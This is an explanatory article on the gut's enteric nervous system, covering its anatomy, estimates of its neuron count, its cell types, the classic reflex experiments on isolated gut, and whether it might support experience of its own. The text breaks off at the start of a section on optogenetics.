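# The enteric nervous system as a second brain: what the gut's neurons do and whether they could support experience

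## What the enteric nervous system is and what the question asks

The enteric nervous system (ENS) is the network of neurons and supporting glial cells in the wall of the gut, from the oesophagus to the anus. It contains several hundred million neurons, by the usual estimate. It moves food along, controls how much fluid crosses the gut lining and adjusts the local blood supply. In the intestine, it can still do this after a surgeon has cut every nerve running to the brain and spinal cord (the central nervous system, or CNS). This independence is why the ENS is called the "second brain". A brain in the ordinary sense is also involved in feeling, but few scientists have asked whether the gut's neurons are too and, if so, whose feeling it would be.

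### The gut's neurons and their connections

The wall of the gut has four main layers. The innermost, the mucosa, touches the food. Around it are the submucosa, which is connective tissue, and then two sheets of muscle. The fibres of the inner sheet circle the gut, and those of the outer sheet run along it. The neurons sit in small clusters called ganglia, which bundles of nerve fibre link into two nets. The myenteric plexus lies between the two muscle sheets and mainly drives the muscle. The submucosal plexus lies in the connective tissue and mainly controls secretion, absorption and blood flow. In both nets the glial cells outnumber the neurons, according to the 2026 review *The Brain‐Gut Axis in Parkinson's Disease Pathology*. The layout varies along the gut. Furness (2012), in *The enteric nervous system and neurogastroenterology*, points out that the oesophagus and stomach, where little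 fluid crosses the lining, have almost no submucosal ganglia.

Unlike most organs, the gut has every part of a reflex in its own wall. Sensory neurons with cell bodies in the gut wall, called intrinsic sensory neurons, respond when food stretches the wall or chemicals reach the lining. They excite interneurons and motor neurons, and the motor neurons make the muscle contract or relax. Spencer and Hu (2020) explain in *Enteric nervous system* that the bladder, the uterus and the lungs depend on the central nervous system for their reflexes. Physiologists had long suspected that the gut had sensory neurons of its own, but firm evidence came only in the mid-1990s.

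In babies with Hirschsprung disease, this circuitry is missing from the last section of the bowel because the ganglia fail to form there. The other tissues are intact, but that section can't push its contents through, and the baby dies unless surgeons remove the affected section.

Extrinsic neurons, whose cell bodies lie outside the gut wall, connect the ENS to the CNS. The vagus nerve runs between the brainstem and the gut and supplies most of the sensory fibres of the oesophagus and stomach. Sympathetic nerves come from the middle part of the spinal cord and mostly inhibit the gut. Pelvic nerves come from the base of the cord and serve the far end of the colon. Most sensory fibres there run to the spinal cord rather than the vagus. Some enteric neurons also send fibres out of the gut, to the pancreas, the gallbladder and the sympathetic ganglia in front of the spine. Those ganglia receive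 input from both the gut and the CNS, so one stretch of gut can influence another without a signal passing through the brain or spinal cord.

*A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of vagus nerve fibres are afferent, meaning they carry signals towards the CNS. The rest are efferent and carry signals away from it. The 80 per cent figure describes the whole nerve, which also serves the throat and lungs. *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure* reports an average of about 83,000 fibres in the abdominal vagus, with wide variation between samples. People have two vagus nerves, but even twice that number is tiny beside several hundred million enteric neurons, so the vagus cannot give the brain a cell-by-cell copy of what the gut's neurons are doing.

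Spencer and Hu write that the ENS can work fully independently of the CNS, while Furness writes that it "is not autonomous". Both are right, because Spencer and Hu are describing what a piece of gut can do alone and Furness is describing how the connected gut normally works. The ENS's independence also varies along the gut. Circuits in the brainstem drive swallowing, and cutting both vagus nerves paralyses the upper oesophagus, even though it has plenty of enteric ganglia. In the stomach, pacemaker cells among the muscle generate the rhythm of contraction, while the brainstem adjusts the strength of the contractions and the stomach's volume. The ENS dominates only in the small and large intestine, and even there the spinal cord controls defecation.

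### From Langley to "The Second Brain"

Anatomists compared nerve clusters in the trunk to brains long before anyone singled out the gut. Barboi and Macefield (2025), in *The autonomic nervous system*, trace the comparison to the eighteenth-century anatomist Jacques-Bénigne Winslow, who called the ganglia beside the spine "little brains". The Cambridge physiologist John Newport Langley gave the gut's own nerves a separate place. In 1898 he proposed the name "autonomic nervous system" for the nerves that govern glands and involuntary muscle, and he included "the local nervous system of the gut". He got the word "autonomic" from Richard Jebb, a professor of Greek, and took it to mean a certain degree of independent action under the control of a higher power.

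By 1905 Langley was using the term "enteric nervous system" for a division separate from the sympathetic and parasympathetic ones. He wanted such names to rest on anatomy, as *Gaskell, Langley, and the "para-sympathetic" idea* records, so the term implied nothing about minds. In 1921 he conceded that "autonomic" implied far more independence from the central nervous system than exists, except perhaps in the wall of the gut. Barboi and Macefield would now drop the word "autonomic" because it has encouraged doctors and scientists to imagine a separate nervous system where there are only local circuits under layers of further control. The phrase "second brain" encourages the same mistake even more strongly.

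For some decades after Langley, many textbooks reduced the enteric neurons to relay stations for signals from the CNS. Michael Gershon, an anatomist and cell biologist at Columbia University, introduced them to general readers in his 1998 book *The Second Brain*. Publishers Weekly's review mentions his reputation as the father of neurogastroenterology, the study of the nerves that control digestion, and describes the book as an account of how scientists uncovered this little-known system and of the gut's complexity.

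Gershon himself limited the phrase in a 2010 interview for Scientific American's *Think Twice*, saying that the second brain "doesn't help with the great thought processes" and that religion, philosophy and poetry are left to the brain in the head. According to him, the gut's neurons exist so that digestion can run on site, without the brain having to manage it through the spinal cord. The article also includes the blunter statement, in the magazine's words rather than his, that the second brain is not the seat of any conscious thoughts or decision-making.

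Gershon's disclaimer was about thought, so it does not rule out experience. Most people believe that a mouse can be in pain, although it cannot do philosophy. In the same interview, he said that some of the information travelling up the vagus nerve is "decidedly unpleasant", which leaves open where the unpleasantness arises.

### Two meanings of "conscious"

Philosophers mark this gap between thought and feeling by distinguishing phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, means that there is something it is like for a system to be in a state, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Access consciousness, Ned Block's term, means that a content is available for reasoning, report and deliberate action. A person who notices a stomach ache, mentions it and decides to skip lunch has both. In his remark, Gershon comes close to denying that the gut has access consciousness,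 and nobody in the debate disagrees, but whether the gut has experience is an open question.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that any functional definition of experience begs the question, so he defines it by example. In *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* (2020), he lists the sting of a stubbed toe, the sound of music and a surge of anger as experiences. The release of growth hormone and the regulation of the heartbeat are not experiences, he adds, although both happen in the brain. If parts of the brain can regulate the body without any experience, then skilful regulation is weak evidence of experience anywhere else, including the gut.

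Gregor Hasler, a psychiatry researcher in Fribourg, Switzerland, has made the most explicit case for taking the gut seriously as a candidate for experience, and he uses a more demanding definition. In *Gut consciousness*, Hasler (2026) requires every experience to have two features. It must be about something, as an ache is about a distended bowel, and its subject must be aware of undergoing it, though this awareness needs no words, self-concept or reflection. Schwitzgebel doubts that all experience has the second feature, even in humans. Hasler's definition therefore makes his own hypothesis harder to support, because enteric states would have to be about the contents or wall of the gut and some subject would also have to be aware of them. He accepts that an organ that only regulated itself, however elaborately, would fail this test, and he does not claim to have shown that the gut passes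 it.

### Two theses about the gut

Hasler usefully splits the idea of gut consciousness into two claims. On the contributory thesis, gut processing makes up a substantial part of the whole animal's single experience. On the partial-subject thesis, gut processing has a simple experience of its own, separate from the person's. A human body would then contain both the person who reads and talks and a much simpler subject, whose states would be something like comfort and discomfort, urgency and calm, tolerance and rejection. Hasler does not credit this simpler subject with thoughts, the ability to report or awareness of anything at a distance.

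Everyday gut feelings such as nausea, butterflies and cramp are part of the person's own experience, so they bear only on the contributory thesis. If the gut had an experience of its own, the person would by definition not have that experience and could not find it by introspection. How much or how little a person feels from the bowel is therefore not evidence for or against a second subject.

Either thesis could be true without the other. If gut signals affect moods, appetites and discomforts all day, but only the person feels them and nothing in the abdomen feels anything, the contributory thesis is true and the partial-subject thesis is false. Hasler calls this the default reading among scientists who study interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The reverse holds if a distended colon is unpleasant for the colon's own network, but the signals that reach the brain make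 almost no difference to the person. Hasler considers this coherent but less plausible. He gives no argument there, but an obvious one is that hunger, nausea and bowel pain are a fair part of human life, so anyone defending this view would have to explain them away as well as show that the gut's network is a second subject.

He considers the contributory thesis well supported and the partial-subject thesis a live, testable hypothesis, for which he proposes a set of tests. He concedes that the ENS's size, independence and rich array of sensors are not in themselves evidence of a second subject. In places he claims more than the anatomy supports. He describes the brain as "a largely reactive listener" to an organ that makes most of its own decisions. That may be a fair description of the intestine, but it doesn't fit the oesophagus or the stomach well, because Furness gives the CNS the leading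 role there.

The contributory thesis has two readings, because "makes up" is ambiguous. On a causal reading, gut signals travel to the brain and change what the person feels. On a constitutive reading, activity in the gut is part of the experience itself, as brain activity is usually supposed to be. Hasler's wording suggests the constitutive reading, since he writes that part of what it is like to be human "is constituted by" states that originate in the gut. But a state can originate in the gut and become an experience only in the brain. Most of the evidence he cites, such as fast signalling from the gut lining to the vagus, would be the same if only the causal reading were true.

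Suppose a person's gut were removed, and the cut nerves and the bloodstream received exactly the signals the gut would have sent. On the causal reading, the person's experience would stay the same, while on the constitutive reading part of it would be gone. The brain would be in the same state either way, so the person would say and do the same things. A change in mood after stimulating a gut nerve can therefore be strong evidence for the causal reading but almost no evidence for or against the constitutive one, which can't be assessed without a theory of what experiences are made of.

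The constitutive reading also seems to conflict with the partial-subject thesis. If a burst of firing in the colon is part of the person's experience, it is hard to see how the same burst could also belong to a second subject. The causal reading avoids this conflict because the gut could have its own dim experience and also send signals that alter the person's.

### The default view

Most people who have thought about the matter would accept the causal reading and reject the partial-subject thesis. On this default view, the gut senses, coordinates and responds without feeling anything. In *Are Garden Snails Conscious?*, a blog post that preceded his essay, Schwitzgebel (2018) asks readers who struggle to imagine a snail without experience to think of dreamless sleep, toy robots and the enteric nervous system. In all three cases, he writes, most people think there is no genuine stream of experience,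 despite some organised behaviour. For example, a sleeper turns over to get comfortable, a robot backs away from a wall, and the intestine moves a meal along.

The 2020 essay keeps the three examples but is more careful about the third. Schwitzgebel notes that the ENS has as many neurons as the brain of a small mammal and can operate when severed from the CNS, but he says only that "it's not clear" that it is a locus of consciousness. He also allows that a snail's brain and behaviour may be significantly simpler than the human ENS. A garden snail's central nervous system has about 60,000 neurons.

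That admission makes the gut a less comfortable example than the toy robot. Someone who grants experience to snails because their nervous systems are complex enough now has to explain what the gut lacks. They could point out that a snail explores its surroundings, learns which foods to avoid, returns to a home range and coordinates its whole body in courtship, while the intestine acts only on what passes through it. But if those abilities are what matter, complexity was not the reason for granting experience to the snail, and the case for the gut has to be judged on what its neurons can do.

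Schwitzgebel's essay does not supply that judgement and was not meant to. He argues that theories of consciousness cannot settle whether snails are conscious, because people choose among the theories partly by their prior opinions about which things are conscious. His use of the gut relies on such a prior opinion, which he expects readers to share before they have looked at any evidence about enteric neurons.

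## Counting and mapping the gut's neurons

Schwitzgebel's comparison between the gut and a small mammal's brain depends on an estimate of the total number of neurons in the gut. Nobody can count them one by one, because the human gut is several metres long and its neurons are scattered through the wall. Researchers instead count the neurons in small samples and scale up.

### How many neurons there are

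A count of the rat stomach is a good small example. For *Morphologies, dimensions and targets of gastric nitric oxide synthase neurons*, researchers cut stomachs open, laid them flat and measured the area of each region. They took samples from each region and stained them for Hu, a protein found in nearly all neurons. Then they counted the ganglia in each sample and the neurons in each ganglion. The calculation for each region was:

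number of neurons = area × ganglia per unit of area × neurons per ganglion

The estimated number of myenteric neurons was about 159,000 in the dome at the top of the stomach, 212,000 in the main body and 67,000 at the lower end. The total was about 438,000, with a standard error of 50,000. The submucosal plexus added only about 11,400.

Neuron counts can be wrong for several reasons. Density varies widely, even within one organ. In the guinea pig stomach, according to *Decoding Gastric Reflexes*, it ranges from about 3,500 neurons per square centimetre at the top to more than 20,000 at the lower end, so a researcher who sampled only the lower end would overestimate the density at the top nearly sixfold. Some older stains miss some of the neurons. The gut wall also stretches when pinned out. If a piece doubles in area, its density halves, and the total is right only if the researcher measured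 the whole organ's area at the same stretch.

Most authors still estimate that the human gut has 200 to 600 million neurons. *Purinergic signaling in the gut neuro-glial-immune axis*, a 2026 review, repeats that range, and *The Microbiota–Gut–Brain Axis in Disorders of Gut–Brain Interaction*, from the same year, gives about 500 million. Hasler gives 400 to 600 million in one place and 200 to 600 million in another. None of these figures comes from the writers' own counts. In *How big is the little brain in the gut?* (2022), Michel, Kuch and colleagues looked into where such numbers came from and found "more anecdotal than actual figures". They then sampled the whole digestive tract in mice, guinea pigs and humans, using the same method and a Hu stain throughout.

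| Species | Myenteric neurons per cm² | Submucosal neurons per cm² | Total in the gut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 35,011 | 16,685 | 2.6 million |
| Guinea pig | 24,315 | 11,850 | 14.6 million |
| Human | 21,698 | 16,367 | 168 million |

The human total of 168 million neurons is below the usual range. Its weak point is the size of the gut, because Michel and colleagues measured the mouse and guinea pig guts themselves but took the human dimensions from the literature, where the stretch may not have matched that of their samples. Still, the error would have to be large for the usual figure of 500 million to be right. The two human densities add up to about 38,000 neurons per square centimetre, so 168 million neurons implies roughly 0.44 square metres of gut wall, while 500 million would need about 1.3 square metres, three times as much. (These areas are for the wall laid flat. Hasler's figure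 of 30 square metres for the digestive surface includes the villi, the tiny projections of the lining.) The 2022 figure is much better founded than the usual one, though a true value of 200 million or somewhat more would not be surprising.

### What the total compares with

If the lower figure of 168 million neurons is right, some popular comparisons overstate the gut's count. Hasler and Stanford Medicine's *The gut's 'second brain'* both give the gut more neurons than the entire spinal cord, but Michel and colleagues found the two about equal in all three species. Hasler also likens the gut to a cat's cortex, but the gut has only about two-thirds of the cortex's roughly 250 million neurons. It has about three-quarters as many neurons as a chicken's brain (some 220 million) and about one five-hundredth as many as the human brain (some 86 billion).

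Hasler is right that no other organ outside the brain and spinal cord has nearly as many neurons as the gut. By the estimate he cites, the heart's own nerve clusters contain tens of thousands of neurons, so the gut has several thousand times as many.

The human gut probably has so many neurons because it is large. The neuron densities in the table differ by less than a factor of two between mouse and human, and Michel and colleagues attribute the differences in the totals to body size and the length of the intestine. The difference between the two species' brains is much greater. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many, while the human gut has about 65 times as many neurons as the mouse gut. The human gut's large total is therefore poor evidence that it does anything more sophisticated than a mouse's gut does. Many of the extra neurons may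 belong to the same local circuitry, repeated along a longer intestine.

### Types of neuron

Whether the enteric nervous system is repetitive depends on what kinds of cell it contains and how they connect. Researchers used to sort enteric neurons by shape, electrical behaviour and chemical stains, and Hasler cites at least 17 classes. Most now use single-cell sequencing. They break up the tissue, isolate single cells or nuclei and read which genes are active in each, then use software to group cells with similar patterns. Enteric neurons are hard to study this way because they make up a small share of the cells in the gut wall and lose their fibres when the tissue is broken up.

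Benthal, May-Zhang and Southard-Smith (2026), in *Building consensus*, review at least 15 mouse datasets, and the larger ones tend to contain more neuron types. A study of 635 adult neurons found seven clusters, one of 727 found nine, and one of about 18,500 nuclei found 22 types. Part of the long disagreement over how many types exist therefore comes from differences in sample size. Benthal and colleagues pooled the comparable data from the myenteric plexus of juvenile and adult mice, about 37,000 cells. The software divided them into 22 clusters, and 14 recognisable neuron types appeared in every dataset. The submucosal plexus, which Li, Morarach and colleagues (2025) profiled in *The transcriptomes, connections and development of submucosal neuron classes in the mouse small intestine*, has only three main types.

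*The Microbiota–Gut–Brain Axis in Disorders of Gut–Brain Interaction* gives a similar list of 21 subtypes. Twelve are motor neurons that contract or relax muscle, two control secretion and blood vessels, four are sensory, and three are interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons. Two-thirds of the known types are therefore output cells, which fits an organ that squeezes and secretes, but the list doesn't show how many cells of each type there are. In the pooled mouse data, about a sixth of the cells carry a sensory label, whereas *Purinergic signaling in the gut neuro-glial-immune axis* puts sensory neurons at about half of the myenteric plexus. The preparation may lose some sensory neurons, or researchers may define the category differently. The second explanation is plausible because, according to *A call for a unified and multimodal definition of cellular identity*, laboratories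 disagree about the number and identity of the classes, and some labels omit the usual term for intrinsic sensory neurons.

There are fewer data on human gut neurons. One of the main human datasets has 1,445 neurons from the colons of cancer patients, which is less than one in 100,000 of the gut's total. The team that collected it found 14 classes of neuron and thought many were similar to those in mice. A second team, using tissue from young organ donors, found only a partial match with mice. Many genes whose activity varies between regions of the mouse intestine did not vary in the same way in humans.

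Glial cells have types too. Muppirala, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Tachykinin signaling defines distinct populations of glia in the enteric nervous system*, found that glia in the lining of the mouse intestine most resemble the brain's immune cells, while those in the muscle layers resemble the glia that surround neurons in other ganglia outside the brain. Drugs acting on a receptor carried by the muscle-layer glia changed how the intestine moved. Counting only neurons therefore leaves out cells that affect what the network does.

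### How much of the wiring is known

A list of neuron types does not show how the gut's circuits work, because the same types can form very different circuits. Some laboratories have begun to link types to functions. Neurobriefs' *Your Gut Has Its Own Group Chat* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Claire Millett and colleagues combined sequencing with circuit tracing in mice and then manipulated particular types of neuron. Some types affected the movement of food or the secretion of fluid, and others affected inflammation or how much the animal ate. The effect on eating is the most relevant to the contributory thesis, because it means that activity in particular enteric neurons can alter the whole animal's behavior.

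Other studies trace the neurons' fibres. Hamnett, Bendrick and colleagues, in *Enteric glutamatergic interneurons regulate intestinal motility*, found that neurons identified in sequencing data by their use of the transmitter glutamate are interneurons whose fibres run along the intestine towards the anus. Julia Kaltschmidt's laboratory at Stanford, which did that work, has also found neurons whose fibres wrap around the mouse colon and form dense, interconnected rings. According to Stanford Medicine, nobody had described these neurons before. Situational Intelligence's *Mapping Enteric Neural Circuits by Anterograde Transsynaptic Tracing* (2026) summarises another method, in which a label crosses from a chosen neuron to the neurons it signals to. Unlike sequencing, this method can show which types of neuron connect.

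No one has produced a wiring diagram of the whole gut of any mammal. Researchers have a set of rules about which types of neuron tend to project where, and detailed reconstructions of a few small pieces. FlyWire, a consortium that maps the fruit fly's brain, has traced 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. Software did the first tracing, and people corrected it over several years. A mouse's gut has as many neurons as about 19 fly brains and a human's as many as 1,200, spread through metres of moving muscle. SPARC's *Anatomic-Functional Mapping of Enteric Neural Circuits*, the page of a colon-mapping project, says that connections within the ENS were difficult to investigate until recently.

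This gap matters more to the partial-subject thesis than the uncertainty about the total does. If the human gut consists of thousands of short circuits that each mostly affect their neighbours, there would be no obvious candidate for a single second subject, however many neurons they contain. If long-range interneurons combine signals from distant stretches and send the results back, the gut is a more serious candidate. Hasler points to contractions that travel for metres as a sign of "genuinely global computation", but local interactions can also produce a travelling wave, as when each spectator in a stadium copies the person in the next seat. A wiring map, unlike a neuron count, could help to separate these possibilities.

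### The connection to the brain

People usually illustrate how separate the gut is from the brain by comparing the number of neurons in the ENS with the number of fibres in the vagus nerve. If there are 500 million enteric neurons and 100,000 vagal fibres, there is one fibre for every 5,000 neurons. Michel and colleagues' neuron total gives about one fibre for every 1,700.

The fibre count is uncertain as well. If each of the two nerves has 83,000 fibres, the average in the donor biopsies, together they have about 166,000, or one for every thousand enteric neurons. If 80 per cent of the fibres are afferent, between 80,000 and 133,000 carry signals towards the brain, or one for every 1,300 to 2,100 enteric neurons, approximately. But the 80 per cent figure is for the whole nerve and comes largely from counts in cats in the 1930s, so it may not hold for the human abdomen. Some abdominal fibres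 also go to the liver and pancreas instead of the gut, and there is no good human figure for how many are left. We can therefore conclude only that there is one afferent fibre for somewhere over a thousand enteric neurons.

Most vagal afferents have their own endings in the muscle or near the lining, where they respond directly to stretch or to chemicals that the gut's sensor cells release. Their main input doesn't come from enteric neurons, so this ratio doesn't mean that each fibre carries a summary of the activity of a thousand neurons. Signals from the gut also travel by other routes. Spinal nerves carry much of the gut's pain signalling, hormones travel in the blood, and Furness notes that a few enteric neurons send their own fibres as far as the spinal cord and brainstem. But Hasler writes that most of the gut's sensory signals end inside the two plexuses and never reach the CNS.

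A narrow nerve doesn't imply a faint experience, either. Each human eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million fibres in its optic nerve, and sight is the richest sense most people have. The gut's ratio is at least ten times more lopsided, but how much a person feels depends on what the fibres carry and what the brain does with it. Whether such a thin link leaves room for a separate subject depends on the role of integration, on which theories of consciousness disagree.

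### Serotonin

The gut makes roughly 90 to 95 per cent of the body's serotonin, a chemical that many people associate with happiness because common antidepressants act on it. That figure alone does not show that the gut produces most of a person's good mood, though people often cite it as if it did.

Most of the gut's serotonin comes from enterochromaffin cells, which are enteroendocrine cells in the gut lining. Neurons make little of it, although Hasler credits the ENS with synthesising 90 to 95 per cent of the body's serotonin. When food presses on the lining or certain chemicals touch it, enterochromaffin cells release serotonin onto the endings of nearby sensory neurons, which then set off the gut's local reflexes. Some of the remaining serotonin enters the blood, where platelets take it up and use it in clotting. Serotonin may also help build the gut, as *Detection of serotonin and serotonin-related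 genes* (Konnikova, 2026) links it to the development of the human gut lining.

Very little of the gut's serotonin gets into the brain, because it hardly crosses the blood-brain barrier, the tight seal formed by the cells that line the brain's blood vessels. The brain makes its own serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that does cross the barrier, and uses a different version of the key enzyme than the gut does. Mice that lack the gut's version have very little serotonin in their gut and blood but nearly normal amounts in their brains. The two supplies are therefore largely separate, and the amount of serotonin in the gut doesn't indicate how much is in the brain.

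The blood-brain barrier keeps gut serotonin out of the brain, so the large amount in the gut does not by itself show that it affects mood. Gut serotonin can still affect how a person feels, because serotonin released by the gut lining can excite endings of the vagus nerve, which then signals the brain. Nausea during chemotherapy arises partly in this way, and drugs that block the serotonin receptors on those endings reduce it. This is a clear case of the contributory thesis on its causal reading, but nausea is little evidence that gut serotonin makes people happy.

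### The cerebellum

Even perfect neuron counts would not show that the gut feels anything, or even that it contributes much to what the person feels. The best reason to think counts can't show this is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. It has about 69 billion neurons, four-fifths of the brain's total and some 400 times as many as the gut.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had learned to walk and talk late, and her gait was unsteady and her speech slightly slurred, but she was plainly conscious. Other parts of her brain may have taken over some of the cerebellum's work as she grew up, but adults who lose much of the cerebellum to a stroke or surgery also stay conscious,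 usually with clumsy movements and sometimes with changes in thinking or emotion. If a person can lack the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons and still have rich experience, the gut's 168 million neurons do not contribute much to it just by being there.

The argument is weaker than it looks against the partial-subject thesis. These patients' experience doesn't depend on a cerebellum, but that doesn't show that a healthy cerebellum has no experience of its own. The person wouldn't know about any such experience, just as they wouldn't know about a second subject in the gut. Anyone who uses the cerebellum as an example of neurons without feeling is assuming that it has none. Nearly everyone assumes this, and reasonably, but it is the same kind of prior opinion that Schwitzgebel relies on for the gut.

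Neuron counts pose some difficulty for anyone who believes the gut is a second subject of experience. If several hundred million neurons were enough to make the gut a serious candidate, the spinal cord, with a similar total, would be nearly as good a candidate, and the cerebellum, with far more, would be a much better one. Someone who accepts the gut and rejects the other two needs a reason other than neuron count, such as the gut's ability to run itself.

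## What a gut removed from the body can do

For more than a century, physiologists have tested the gut's ability to run itself, either by cutting the nerves that reach it from outside or by removing a length of gut and keeping it alive in warm, oxygenated salt solution (ex vivo). Ex vivo experiments can't test the contributory thesis, because an isolated gut has no animal's experience to contribute to. They matter for the partial-subject thesis because they show what the gut can do without the brain. Oddly, that thesis also implies that if the gut's own network can feel, a mouse colon that still senses and responds to stretch in a dish is about as good a candidate for feeling as it was inside the mouse.

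### The founding experiments

In the mid-nineteenth century, the surgeon Joseph Lister saw intestines keep moving after he cut every nerve in the mesentery, the membrane that carries nerves and blood vessels to the gut. Mazzuoli-Weber and Schemann (2015), in *Mechanosensitivity in the enteric nervous system*, trace the idea that the gut can work independently to this observation.

Two London physiologists, William Bayliss and Ernest Starling, described the movements in *The movements and innervation of the small intestine* (1899). They cut the nerves running to the intestine in anaesthetised dogs, but left the intestine in place with its blood supply. When they stretched the gut at one point, the muscle contracted on the side nearer the mouth and relaxed on the other side. They called this the law of the intestine.

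A gut with cut nerves still receives hormones in the blood. The German pharmacologist Paul Trendelenburg removed that influence too by taking small intestine out of guinea pigs. He filled it with fluid and reported the results in *Physiologische und pharmakologische Versuche über die Dünndarmperistaltik* (1917). According to *The Enteric Nervous System and Its Emerging Role as a Therapeutic Target*, he was the first to reproduce the peristaltic response reliably in completely isolated intestine, using a stimulus he could easily adjust. He found that rapid stretch set off the response readily, while slow stretch had to go much further and eventually failed to set it off at all. Pharmacologists still call this kind of isolated gut a Trendelenburg preparation.

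After either operation, the severed ends of the outside nerve fibres stay in the gut wall and can release transmitter for some hours, but they no longer carry signals from the brain or spinal cord.

Another early physiologist, Rudolf Magnus, stripped away layers of the gut wall to find which one peristalsis depended on. Peristalsis survived the loss of the mucosa and submucosa but stopped when he removed the myenteric plexus. Pacemaker cells lie in the same layer, so he probably removed some of those too. Magnus also noticed that stretch sometimes produced the contraction without the relaxation, an early exception to the law of the intestine.

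### The peristaltic reflex

The response that Bayliss and Starling described is now called the peristaltic reflex. In its usual form it has five steps:

1. A pellet of food or faeces stretches the wall, or chemicals from it reach the lining.
2. Intrinsic sensory neurons fire and excite interneurons, some of which run up the gut and some down.
3. The interneurons running up excite motor neurons that release acetylcholine, and the ring of muscle above the pellet contracts.
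4. The interneurons running down excite motor neurons that release nitric oxide, among other transmitters, and the muscle below the pellet relaxes.
5. The pellet moves a little way down and stretches a new piece of wall, where the steps begin again.

Without the fifth step, the gut would squeeze once and stop. Dinning, Wiklendt and colleagues (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of peristalsis in the isolated rabbit distal colon*, call the whole cycle a neuromechanical loop, because half of it runs through neurons and half through the movement of the contents. They tested the idea on pieces of colon, 15 to 27 centimetres long, from six rabbits. They closed both ends, slowly filled each piece with fluid, filmed its width and measured the pressure inside at every centimetre. A rise in pressure where the wall narrows means the muscle there is contracting, but a rise where the wall widens probably means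 fluid from elsewhere is pushing it open.

Contractions that travelled followed an average widening of the gut of 2.7 millimetres, compared with 1.6 millimetres for contractions that stayed in place. The two ranges overlapped a good deal, so the amount of stretch alone did not determine whether a contraction would travel. The wall ahead of a moving mass of fluid also relaxed actively, as the loop requires.

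Mazzuoli-Weber and Schemann's own experiments suggest that single neurons in the gut can combine the sensing, relaying and acting that the five steps seem to assign to separate cells. They pressed on ganglia in guinea pig intestine after blocking the signals between neurons, so that a cell could fire only if it sensed the pressure itself. Interneurons and motor neurons responded in equal proportion. In some regions, up to 60 per cent of all enteric neurons respond to mechanical force. Mazzuoli-Weber and Schemann therefore hypothesise that a motor neuron could sense the squeeze it has just caused and adjust it without involving another neuron. If they are right, a good deal of the gut's control takes place inside single cells.

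### What the muscle does without neurons

Some of the gut's movements hardly depend on neurons. Pacemaker cells called interstitial cells of Cajal produce slow electrical waves. *A Wireless Implant for Gastrointestinal Motility Disorders* gives their rate as about three a minute in the stomach, twelve in the duodenum and eight in the ileum. A slow wave often only brings the muscle closer to contracting, and enteric neurons that fire at the right moment then trigger the contraction.

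Segmentation, in which short rings of contraction churn the food without moving it far, is a good example of this division of labour. *The myogenic and neurogenic components of the rhythmic segmentation motor patterns* concludes that the pacemaker cells generate the rhythm, and reports that the pattern can appear even when a drug has blocked nerve conduction. In a living animal, though, the neurons usually have to provide a stimulus before the pattern starts.

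The muscle can also feed back on the neurons. *Multiple Neural Oscillators and Muscle Feedback Are Required* combined films of isolated guinea pig intestine with a computer model. The contractions came in bursts. One mechanism set their rate within a burst, and another set the interval between bursts. In the model, the second mechanism depended on pauses in the firing of sensory neurons and on signals caused by the contraction.

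To find out whether a movement needs neurons, physiologists usually add tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, which stops nerve impulses but leaves gut muscle able to contract. A movement that continues despite the poison is no evidence of complex processing in the enteric nervous system. Even one that stops may have needed the neurons only to switch it on. *Neurogenic and Myogenic Properties of Pan-Colonic Motor Patterns and Their Spatiotemporal Organization*, a study of rat colon, suggests that neurons and pacemaker cells work together so closely that it may be a mistake to attribute a pattern to only one of them.

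### The colonic motor complex

The colonic motor complex is a better candidate for sophisticated neural activity. It is a rhythmic, nerve-driven wave of contraction that travels along the colon. An isolated mouse colon produces one every three to five minutes, and guinea pig and human colons produce them too. Unlike the loop that Dinning and colleagues studied, it does not need moving contents, because it keeps recurring when the colon is stretched over a fixed rod.

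For *Identification of a rhythmic firing pattern* (2018), Nick Spencer's laboratory at Flinders University in Adelaide imaged neurons in isolated mouse colon while an electrode recorded from the muscle nearby. Neurons in large numbers of ganglia fired together about twice a second, and they fired before the muscle's voltage changed. Earlier researchers had seen the rhythm in the muscle, but this was the first direct observation of the neurons producing it.

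To find out how far the synchrony reached, Spencer, Travis and colleagues (2021), in *Long range synchronization within the enteric nervous system underlies propulsion*, placed whole mouse colons, 6 to 7 centimetres long, in a bath at 35 °C. They attached two electrodes to the muscle, 1 to 30 millimetres apart, and filmed the colon as they filled it with fluid. Each time an excitatory motor neuron fires, it causes a small voltage change in the muscle, so the electrodes gave an indirect record of the neurons' rhythm. In 80 of 87 fillings, a contraction started near the upper end and travelled down. Well before it reached the lower electrode, the muscle there was already receiving about two pulses a second, in step with those at the upper electrode.

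The moving fluid might have caused this by stretching both places. To check, Spencer and colleagues replaced the fluid with a metal rod, which stretched the colon but could not move along it. The pulses stayed in step, and they still did after a drug paralysed the muscle, even with the electrodes 50 millimetres apart. When the researchers added tetrodotoxin, the muscle kept producing bursts, at about one pulse a second, but these were not coordinated beyond 7 millimetres. The muscle can therefore coordinate neighbouring patches without the neurons, but not most of the colon.

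Even so, the whole colon doesn't contract at once, apparently because inhibitory motor neurons fire at the same time as excitatory ones and send their fibres mostly downwards, so the muscle ahead of the contraction receives more inhibition than excitation. When the team blocked nitric oxide production in four colons, the delay disappeared, and the muscle at the lower electrode fired almost continuously. They say they do not know how the contraction then advances into the inhibited region.

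The pulses were only loosely synchronized. At distant sites they could drift apart by 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the timing varied more the further apart the electrodes were. The 2021 experiments also recorded from only two sites at a time. Spencer and colleagues suggest that most or all of the mouse colon's 30,000 or so myenteric neurons receive the rhythm. This is a reasonable inference from the two studies, but the team did not measure it.

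### Switching on one type of neuron

Recordings show which neurons are active during a movement, but not which ones cause it. To test which ones do, researchers use optogenetics. They breed mice in which one type of neuron carries a light-sensitive channel, so that a flash of blue light makes only those cells fire.

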